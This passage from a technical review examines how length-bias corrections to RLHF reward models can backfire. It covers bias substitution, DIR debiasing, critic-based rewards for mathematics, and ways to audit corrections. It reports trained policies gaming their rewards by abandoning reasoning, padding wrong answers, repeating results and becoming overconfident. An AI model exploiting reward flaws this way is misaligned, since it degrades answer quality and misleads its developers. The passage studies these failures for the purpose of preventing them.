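A correction can also remove exactly the right amount of length bias and still make a policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues work this out for a linear reward and normally distributed features. Suppose the reward is

length + confidence + quality,

where only quality matters to users, and each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the starting policy's answers. Short answers tend to sound more confident because they leave out caveats, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Length and quality have a correlation of 0.3, and confidence and quality are unrelated.

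Under the usual objective, training shifts each feature's average by that feature's weight in the reward plus each other feature's weight times the correlation between the two, with the total divided by β. With β = 1, the trained policy's averages are as follows.

| Reward | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Without the length term | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

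Removing the length term doubles the shift in confidence, although the weight on confidence hasn't changed. The length bonus had kept confidence lower by favouring answers with caveats. Quality falls because the bonus had also favoured some better answers.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term bias substitution for cases when another spurious feature moves and true quality falls or stays the same. If another spurious feature moves but quality rises, they call the result a contaminated success. They call it over-correction when quality falls and no other spurious feature moves.

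The outcome depends on both the reward and the starting policy. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, removing the same length term would lower average confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores from a fixed audit distribution are not enough to distinguish these outcomes.

To look for substitution in real training, they then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on chat prompts, using the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and subtracting λ points from its score per 100 tokens. They ran 600 steps four times for each value of λ.

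| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The length penalty worked as intended on length and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. On TriviaQA, where the policy had to write an answer and state its confidence, accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4. Confidence also predicted correctness less well, with the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of this, so the penalty must be responsible.

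The policy became overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell, though its confidence also rose. The harm is clear, but the mechanism is less clear. A reward model that scores confident answers higher would explain the rise in confidence, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or check whether the policy refused more questions. The runs at λ = 8 varied a good deal, with a 95% interval for accuracy from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 were at or near the limit of statistical significance.

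Shorter answers could also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO runs, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

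These runs tested only the crudest correction, a fixed penalty per token. A fitted curve or a jointly trained bias model could cause the same kind of substitution, because the shift in the linear example comes from removing the length term, whatever method is used. Nobody has yet measured whether either one does.

### DIR: removing information about length

The most extensive PPO comparison of jointly trained reward models comes from Li, Cheng and colleagues, whose method is called DIR (debiasing via information optimisation for reward models). Instead of a correlation, it penalises mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another:

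I(X; Y) = average of log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

This is zero only if X and Y are independent, so it also detects curved relations that a Pearson correlation misses. If z is the reward model's predicted preference between two answers and b is a label for the bias, the goal is to maximise

I(z; prompt and both answers) − λ · I(z; b).

Neither term is practical to compute directly, so DIR replaces each with a bound. A standard lower bound on the first term is the ordinary preference loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant. Training on preferences therefore already increases this term.

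For length, b records only whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. The reward model computes its prediction from the answers' internal states, so the prediction can't contain more information about b than those states do. DIR trains a small classifier q to guess b from Δh, the chosen answer's final internal state minus the rejected one's. It then penalises

average over pairs i of [ log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − average over pairs j of log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ) ].

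The first part of the penalty is high when the classifier identifies the longer answer. The second part measures how well the same guesses would fit labels from other pairs. If the chosen answer is longer in half of the pairs, a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 90% produces a penalty of 1.10, while one that always gives it 50% produces zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model on the preference loss plus λ times the penalty. The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign that would make training increase the information about length, so a reimplementation of DIR needs to remove it.

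DIR compares two answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't create a false length effect as they can with LOWESS, ODIN or FiMi-RM. But it treats a length gap of 10 tokens the same as one of 1,000. It can also remove reward for quality if the longer answer wins by a larger margin because it is better.

Li, Cheng and colleagues trained their reward models on 80,000 preference pairs. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they tested. They take the 0.533 correlation as a sign that the ordinary model had learned to favour long answers, even though the chosen answers in its training data were shorter on average. The correlation could also come from differences between prompts, which a method that works within pairs would not change. The comparison does not include a within-prompt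 correlation, which would settle this.

They used each reward model to train two policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts. One policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone preference training, and the other from an OpenRLHF version of Llama-3-8B, which had not. The comparison included Shen and colleagues' product of experts, ALBM, a penalty of 0.001 per unit of length, and the published Skywork reward model without correction. The nine benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, code and instruction following. The third column leaves out TriviaQA.

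| Reward used in PPO | Llama-3.1: nine benchmarks | Llama-3.1: without TriviaQA | OpenRLHF: nine benchmarks | Llama-3.1 on AlpacaEval: raw / length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 62.8 | 66.6 | 55.7 | – |
| Skywork | 63.3 | 65.1 | 56.9 | 29.4% / 13.2% |
| Length penalty | 61.4 | 63.1 | 56.5 | – |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 65.0 | 57.9 | 26.6% / 11.4% |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 65.4 | 57.7 | 26.8% / 10.6% |
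| DIR | 66.2 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 31.3% / 19.7% |

DIR had the highest average on both policies. For Llama-3.1, about three quarters of DIR's gain over the starting policy came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Every method in the table raised that score by at least 14 points, so the starting policy may have lost points for the form of its answers rather than for lack of knowledge. Without TriviaQA, DIR's average is less than a point above the starting policy's, and every other method's average is below it.

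The length penalty did the most damage to Llama-3.1, lowering accuracy on GSM8K from 83.9% to 76.0% and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 72.8% to 65.5%. It did no such damage to the OpenRLHF policy, so whether a given penalty per token does harm depends on the policy.

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the Llama-3.1 policy trained with DIR averaged 679 tokens per answer, compared with 722 for ALBM and 754 for the baseline. A Qwen3 judge preferred the DIR policy's answers to the baseline's 54.3% of the time. DIR also had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval than the other reward models. Judges usually rate longer answers higher, so shorter answers that win more often are good evidence of improvement. The results for the OpenRLHF policy were less clear. The Skywork reward had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval than DIR (10.2% against 9.5%), and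 DIR led only after length control.

How much bias is removed again depends on λ. Li, Cheng and colleagues used λ = 1. On RM-Bench, where equal accuracy on easy and hard pairs would mean no preference for elaborate style, accuracy at that setting was 88.9% on easy pairs and 47.9% on hard ones. With λ = 10, the figures were 74.9% and 64.4%, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.2%. But the stronger penalty reduced accuracy on RewardBench, so the model used in PPO kept much of its preference for style.

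Changing the label b lets DIR handle other features. In one test, Li, Cheng and colleagues added a small number of mislabelled pairs that made a reward model prefer bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%.

They also trained one reward model against length and flattery together, after planting "Yes, you are right" in some of the training answers. With 40% of the data affected, accuracy when the wrong answer contained the flattering phrase was 82.6% for an ordinary model, 88.6% for a model corrected only for flattery, and 84.4% for one corrected for both. Adding the second correction raised the length correlation slightly, from 0.424 to 0.445. The two corrections therefore weakened each other a little, but both biases stayed below their original level. The results don't show how the length-only model responded to flattery, which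 would have been the most useful test for bias substitution.

### How strongly to correct

A program can check answers to mathematics problems, so researchers can fit a length curve with quality held fixed. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used this to study what a policy does as the correction gets stronger. They started with a critic, the network that PPO trains to predict how well an answer will do. They trained it on checked mathematics answers, froze it, and used its predictions as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

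The critic was biased against long answers. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length had a correlation of −0.43. An early policy trained with the raw score as its reward shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps; in the paper's words, it "simply stops reasoning".

Answers were divided into ten groups by length. The bias estimate for each group is the average of two differences. The first is the average score of the group's correct answers minus the average score of all correct answers, and the second is the same difference for incorrect answers. Subtracting a group's estimate from each of its scores corrects for length without treating the lower accuracy of long answers as bias. This method is close to the regression on both length and quality that recovers the true length bonus.

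They then trained policies on the continuous corrected score at four strengths. Strength is how much the correction varies among eight answers to one problem, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. The 56% run applied the whole curve. The 16% run applied it only up to 2,828 tokens and the 34% run only up to 3,558, and both kept the correction constant for longer answers. They measured accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

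| Debiasing strength | Training steps | Change in answer length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Answers got shorter with no correction and longer with the full curve correction, under which 97% of them eventually reached the 5,120-token limit. The policy trained with the full correction had the highest peak accuracy in the paper, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained with a checker, but it ended with the lowest accuracy of the four policies.

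A single curve probably couldn't have removed the bias for every answer. The paper's final method uses a slightly different version of the curve. With that version, score still fell with length among correct answers (correlation −0.26) but rose with length among incorrect ones (+0.22). A policy could then raise its reward by making wrong answers longer, even though the correction was about right on average.

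The four rows don't identify the best strength, and the change in direction is more convincing than the exact accuracies. Each row comes from a single run, the runs lasted for different numbers of steps, and one AIME problem is worth more than three percentage points. The paper lowers the 29.2% peak to 25.7% to correct for the luck in picking the best of many evaluations.

The failing policy also learned to repeat its result, which a length curve doesn't measure. By step 250 of the 56% run, the average answer stated its result 68 times, up from 1.8 at the start. Across checkpoints, this repetition tracked the fall in accuracy more closely than length did. Switching to advantages computed within groups, as GRPO does, made answers reach the token limit sooner. Dividing by the group's standard deviation increased the influence of the length correction, as in the two-prompt example.

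Limiting how much reward the policy could gain did work. The final method gives a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising a score further above the threshold adds no reward. Three runs with this reward kept average length within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps, even though their length correction was stronger than in any row of the table. One of them averaged 41.1% across four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for the policy trained with a checker. This method would be harder to apply to a chat reward, which has no natural threshold between right and wrong. Still, the result suggests that the form of the reward can matter as much as the fit of the correction.

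### Refitting during training

A correction also becomes outdated as the policy changes. In the runs with a threshold, the critic stayed about as good at ranking answers, but the share of answers it rewarded drifted upwards. This share was at most 1 point above the share of correct answers at the start, and about 5 points above it by step 300. The developers had fitted the curve and the threshold on 512 answers and never updated them.

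Refitting a curve would take very little compute. GRPO already scores several answers to every prompt, so each batch contains the data needed to estimate the within-prompt slope, and even a LOWESS fit is quick. The critic's correction needs 512 scored answers, each checked for correctness, while training the critic took 901 GPU-hours.

Refitting the curve is not always enough, however. *Unlocking the Critic* lowered the token limit to 4,096 and refitted the curve before training, but answers with the same outcome still scored differently depending on their length. Multiplying the curve by 1.7 removed the gap. With this correction, the reward exceeded true accuracy by an average of only 1.4 points over 310 steps.

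Frequent refitting also has risks. If a policy starts giving fuller answers to prompts that need them, longer answers in the next batch may be better, and a new curve would subtract part of that improvement from the reward. If the policy instead settles on a narrow range of lengths, the denominator of the slope becomes small and the estimate noisy. Averaging the slope over many batches would reduce the noise, but the correction would still subtract part of any real improvement.

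A jointly trained reward model takes much more work to update. Training DIR took 67 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 50 for an ordinary reward model. Retraining once or twice during a run is practical, but the preference loss needs labelled pairs, so people or a judge must compare the policy's new answers before the model can adapt to them. Updating the reward model also changes its scores for reasons unrelated to length, which makes the policy's progress harder to follow.

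The decorrelation penalties in ODIN and FiMi-RM use only scores and lengths, so developers might be able to compute them on the policy's latest answers without labelling new pairs, while keeping the original labelled pairs for the preference loss. None of the experiments here tried this or compared a curve refitted during training with one left fixed.

### Which comparisons are missing

Li, Cheng and colleagues compared three jointly trained corrections using the same policies, prompts and PPO settings, and DIR outperformed the product of experts and ALBM. The only post-hoc correction they tested was a fixed length penalty, as in the policy experiments with ODIN and FiMi-RM. These results are good evidence that joint training beats a fixed penalty per token, but none of the experiments compared it with a well-fitted regression curve.

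The best-of-64 experiment compares two post-hoc corrections and includes no jointly trained model. Joint training outperformed LOWESS in CoLD's experiments, but those fitted one LOWESS curve across all problems. Lamparth and colleagues found that a pooled curve created a preference for longer answers on GSM8K, so much of LOWESS's disadvantage probably came from pooling rather than from correcting the scores after training.

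No experiment here compares a policy trained with PPO or GRPO on LOWESS scores with one trained on a jointly debiased reward. None tests a within-prompt curve against DIR either, which would be the fairest comparison because both measure length within prompts. Such a test could use the same preference pairs, starting policy and number of updates for each run, and include a third run that refits the curve during training. It should report accuracy on open questions, stated confidence and flattery as well as length, because the GRPO runs with a length penalty would have looked successful on length and multiple-choice accuracy alone.

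## What an auditor can check

An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a correction without having built it, needs to find out what the correction removed, whether the bias is gone from the reward, and whether a policy trained on the corrected reward is better than one trained on the original. A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the next. In the GRPO runs with a length penalty, the first question was easy to answer because the penalty removed a fixed number of points per token, but the policy still became less accurate on open questions.

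### Refitting and undoing a post-hoc adjustment

With post-hoc adjustment, an auditor can find exactly what the correction removed by subtracting an answer's corrected score from its original score. To verify that amount, an outsider needs the original scores, the definition of the feature, the answers used to fit the correction, and the fitted curve or coefficients. The definition has to be precise, since "length" could mean characters or tokens, with or without code. Arena already publishes its style coefficients, so this much disclosure is practical.

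The check itself takes little computing.

1. Measure the feature again from the text of the answers.
2. Refit the curve to the original scores and compare it with the published one.
3. Resample whole prompts at random, refit, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the refitted curves gives an interval at each length.
4. Add the curve back to the corrected scores and confirm that the original scores return.
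5. List every pair of answers whose order the correction reversed.

In the earlier example, a short and a long answer had corrected scores of 0.2 and 0.0. Adding back the curve's values at their lengths, 0.9 and 1.2, returns the original scores of 1.1 and 1.2. The long answer originally scored higher, so this pair belongs on the list of reversals. An auditor can use the intervals, which will be wide at lengths with few answers, to judge which reversals to trust. If a reversal appears in only half of the refits, they give little reason to rank either answer higher.

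Someone then has to read a sample of the reversed pairs. Fein and colleagues ran a similar check on their correction of the bias against answers that express doubt, using 257 cases on RewardBench 2 in which the correction changed the preferred answer. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10, without being shown which version of the reward had preferred it. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, so the correction had changed choices in the intended direction. These ratings don't show whether the new choices were better, and average accuracy on the benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

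Corrections inside the network are almost as easy to inspect, but the auditor needs the reward model's weights as well as the direction or the list of neurons.

### Why a correlation near zero proves little

Developers often answer the second question by reporting that length and the corrected score are uncorrelated. On the data used for fitting, a straight-line correction guarantees this. The fitted slope is b̂ = Cov(r, c) / Var(c), so

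Cov(r − b̂c, c) = Cov(r, c) − b̂ · Var(c) = 0.

The result would be the same if r were a list of random numbers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, with several features, subtracting one feature's term sets the reward's measured reliance on that feature to zero on the audit distribution and leaves its reliance on the others unchanged. LOWESS gets close to zero for much the same reason. ODIN and FiMi-RM are trained to reduce a correlation, so a low correlation on their training answers is equally weak evidence.

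New prompts make a better test, provided the auditor measures the slope within each prompt. Several works include a check that needs only the final reward. One of them, *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), adds a causal regularisation term to reward-model training. Its check samples 50 answers per prompt, ranks them by reward, and averages the length at each rank. Every prompt contributes one answer to every rank, so differences between prompts cancel out. If the average length rises towards the top rank, best-of-50 will lengthen answers.

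Some of that rise could still reflect quality, so rewrites are useful. *CoLD* plots the scores of original reasoning steps and of longer, equivalent versions, and the two distributions became much more alike after its correction. Comparing each step with its own rewrite would be a stricter test. If padding raised half of the scores by 0.2 and lowered the other half by 0.2, the two distributions could look similar even though padding affected every step.

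Third, an auditor can split accuracy by whether the better or worse answer has more of the feature. Shinoda and colleagues did this for all five of their features and found that their correction lowered accuracy on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, even though paragraph count was among the features it targeted.

### What disappears with the bias expert

Once developers delete the bias expert, a jointly trained reward model gives only one score per answer, so an auditor has no uncorrected score to compare it with. If the main expert scores a long answer 0.5 and a short one 1.3, the auditor can't tell whether training removed a large length bonus, a small one or none. The auditor also can't list the preferences that the correction reversed, because that requires knowing the original order. The training data don't help, since the preference loss determined only the sum of the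 two experts' scores.

An auditor can still test the second question, because rewrites, within-prompt slopes and split accuracies need only the final reward. The auditor can only partly test the third, by training a policy on the main expert and comparing it with the starting policy, because the policy that an uncorrected reward would have produced is not available for comparison.

Developers could restore most of the missing checks by keeping a few things.

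| What to keep | What an auditor can do with it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The bias expert | Compute the combined score and list the pairs that the main expert orders differently | The combined score may differ from what an ordinary reward model would have learned |
| A control model, trained on the same pairs without a bias expert | Compare rewards, and train a baseline policy | Two networks also differ for reasons unrelated to length |
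| Several random seeds for both models | Estimate how much two training runs differ by chance | Each seed costs another training run |
| Loss weights and other settings | Repeat the training and vary the strength of the correction | Repeating it also requires the preference data |

The bias expert can be very cheap to keep. ODIN's length head is a single vector of weights on a network that developers keep anyway. With it, an auditor can compute

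quality score + k × length score

for any k between 0 and 1, and so undo the correction gradually without retraining. FiMi-RM produces a rough control model as part of its procedure, because its first stage trains an ordinary reward model. Developers only need to save that checkpoint, although the final model has had more training.

Comparing the main expert with a control model can mislead unless the control is trained with several seeds. Suppose the control orders 12% of test pairs differently from the main expert, but two controls with different seeds disagree with each other on 9%. Much of the 12% could be due to the choice of seed. The control should also receive the same number of updates as the main expert, which FiMi-RM's ordinary baseline did not.

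Loss weights matter because a developer can lower the bias measure just by raising one. Li and colleagues found with DIR that doing so also lowers RewardBench accuracy. A reader who sees only the bias correlation would pick the model with the stronger penalty.

### Bias models with and without a curve

A saved bias model is much easier to audit if length is its only input, because an auditor can plot its output for every length from 1 to 1,000 tokens and see everything it can do. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* plots FiMi-RM's curve at several points in training, so readers can see how its shape changed. The curve doesn't give the size of the correction. To estimate that, an auditor could fit the same curve to the control model's scores and to the main expert's, and compare the two slopes.

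An auditor can't draw such a plot for a bias expert that reads the text, as in the method of Shen and colleagues, because its output could depend on anything in the answer. Its accuracy suggests that it learned more than length. An auditor can still regress its score on length and measure the remaining variation. If that remainder predicts which of two equally long answers people prefer, the bias expert has learned some quality or some other bias. This test can reveal a problem, but passing it is weaker evidence than a complete curve.

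### Length can remain inside the network

Older work on language understanding suggests that an auditor who looked inside the main expert for traces of length would find the results hard to interpret. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied versions of BERT, an early language model, that researchers had trained alongside a weak bias model, some with a product of experts and others with related methods.

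Researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect a biased feature from the network's internal state. One such feature was whether every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first. To measure how easily the probe could extract the feature, they divided the number of bits needed to send the correct labels without the internal state by the number needed with it. This ratio is called compression, and a value of 1 means that using the internal state saves no bits.

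On MultiNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, compression for this feature was 1.9 before training on the task, 3.2 after ordinary training and 4.0 after joint training with a product of experts. Yet the jointly trained model relied on the feature less. On HANS pairs where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, its accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary model. The correlation between robustness and compression was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and feature, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 in the seventh.

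Each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models, and some of the increases in compression were tiny. For negative words in the FEVER fact-checking data, for example, compression rose from 2.97 to 3.00 with a product of experts. On another dataset, two debiased models were more robust than the ordinary one but had lower compression. But strengthening one of the debiasing methods steadily raised compression, which supports a causal link for that method.

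Mendelson and Belinkov don't think the extra information is necessarily harmful. A model may need to recognise a misleading feature to discount it. Finding that a reward model's internal state h encodes length would not show that the score depends on length. If the final layer is linear with weights w, and p is the direction that represents length, the size of w · p also matters.

There seems to be no published test of this effect on reward models trained with a bias expert. The nearest evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, whose newer reward models had been trained on data curated to remove a preference for verbose answers. Removing a verbosity direction still changed those models' scores, so the scores still depended on verbosity despite the curation. A direct test would train the same length probe on a main expert and on its control model, which would take little compute. Mendelson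 and Belinkov also probed for sentence length, and average compression was 2.24 for the debiased models and 1.49 for the ordinary one. But the ordinary model's figure varied by 1.2 between runs, and none of the models had been debiased for length.

### Why fixed answers can't settle the third question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably separate success from bias substitution or over-correction, so better benchmarks of existing answers can't solve the problem. The result covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length, any combination of the two, and any other measure based on the original reward, the corrected reward, the features and even the true quality of every audit answer.

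The proof constructs four cases that look identical in the audit. As in the earlier linear example, the original reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction removes the length term. In the audit answers, the three features are uncorrelated with one another. The cases differ only in the starting policy, whose answers may have correlated features. Under the usual training objective, removing the length term changes the trained policy's averages by

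change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β.

With β = 1, four starting policies give four outcomes.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
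| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Over-correction |

The audit data and both rewards are the same in every row, so every audit score is too. Knowing the true quality of the audit answers doesn't help, because the missing information is about the starting policy.

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the middle two rows. Confidence then falls, which still qualifies as "substitution" because the paper's definition includes a change in either direction. That definition is loose, since a policy that becomes less overconfident has hardly moved to a new exploit. The table uses −0.5 instead, which avoids the objection and leaves the proof intact.

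The theorem assumes bounded rewards, features that don't duplicate one another, and a policy that reaches the optimum of its training objective. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed, which is only roughly true of text, because a very short answer can't contain many exclamation marks. The claim needs only one set of four examples, so these assumptions are less restrictive than they look, but the theorem also doesn't show how often audits mislead in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

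The proof also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, an auditor can weight each answer by exp(r/β), normalise the weights within each prompt, and estimate the trained policy's averages without training it. This works only for mild optimisation (large β), because when β is small, a few high-scoring answers determine the estimate.

The theorem describes a correction to an existing reward, but the argument also applies to joint training. If a main expert had learned confidence + quality, it would lead to the same four outcomes.

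Measures based only on rankings also miss changes in the size of the scores. When Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction from one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. Accuracy changed by less than a point for all three Skywork models. If every score difference shrank by that factor, PPO would behave as if β were about four times larger, and the policy would stay closer to its starting point. Best-of-N would not change, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel most of the effect. Removing the length direction shrank the gap by only 2% to 11% in the four newer models.

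### What evidence would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can identify the outcome by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The auditor needs each policy's average true quality and its average for every spurious feature other than the target. This second theorem nearly restates the definitions, since changes in these averages define the outcomes, so its practical value is as a list of what to measure.

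An auditor can directly observe true quality only for tasks with checkable answers. Chat needs human ratings or a judge that doesn't share the reward's biases. The list of measured features is never complete, so an auditor can show at most that no measured feature changed. Averages can also hide opposite changes, such as half of the answers becoming more confident and the other half less confident.

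Lamparth and colleagues apply this standard in their survey of 30 mitigation works. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the survey's re-evaluation. Another 12 report better policies but not the required changes in other features, and the remaining 13 don't measure the policy's true quality. None of the works measured a trained policy's confidence, although a length penalty can plausibly affect it by discouraging caveats.

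The survey means that a published claim to have removed length bias usually answers the second question but not the third. It doesn't mean that the 30 methods failed. The standard is new and strict, and one of the five works with a decline is Fein and colleagues' own method, which mostly improved results.

### A test protocol for both approaches

The following protocol applies in the same way to a fitted curve and a jointly trained reward model. It combines the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues with the checks above.

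1. **Fix the claim in advance.** Define the feature, state how much of its effect counts as legitimate, and choose the other features to track. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and flattery. Decide how large a fall in quality would count as failure.
2. **Obtain an uncorrected reward.** For post-hoc adjustment, this is the original score. For joint training, it is a control model with the same data, starting weights and number of updates, and both models need several seeds. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after correction.
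3. **Test the reward on new prompts.** Sample several answers to each prompt and measure the slope within prompts. Score paired rewrites, and split accuracy by whether the better answer is longer or shorter. Have people compare a random sample of reversed pairs without knowing which reward preferred which answer.
4. **Train matched policies.** Start with best-of-N, which needs no training, then run PPO or GRPO with the original and corrected rewards. Keep the prompts, settings and number of steps the same, and use several seeds. Repeat the comparison from a second starting policy of a different model family, because the theorem's four outcomes differ only in the starting policy.
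5. **Measure the new answers.** Report quality, length, confidence and flattery for every policy, with intervals. Include open questions with known answers, since multiple-choice accuracy missed the damage in the GRPO runs. Measure the within-prompt slope again on these answers to see whether the correction still fits.
6. **If quality falls, weaken the correction.** Multiply the fitted curve by several values between 0 and 1, or retrain the joint model with smaller debiasing weights, and repeat steps 4 and 5. If some weaker version beats the uncorrected reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something that made answers better.
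7. **Repeat the fit on different data.** Fit the curve, or train the joint model, once with human preferences and once with a judge's. If one version improves the policy and the other harms it, the result depends on who supplied the labels.
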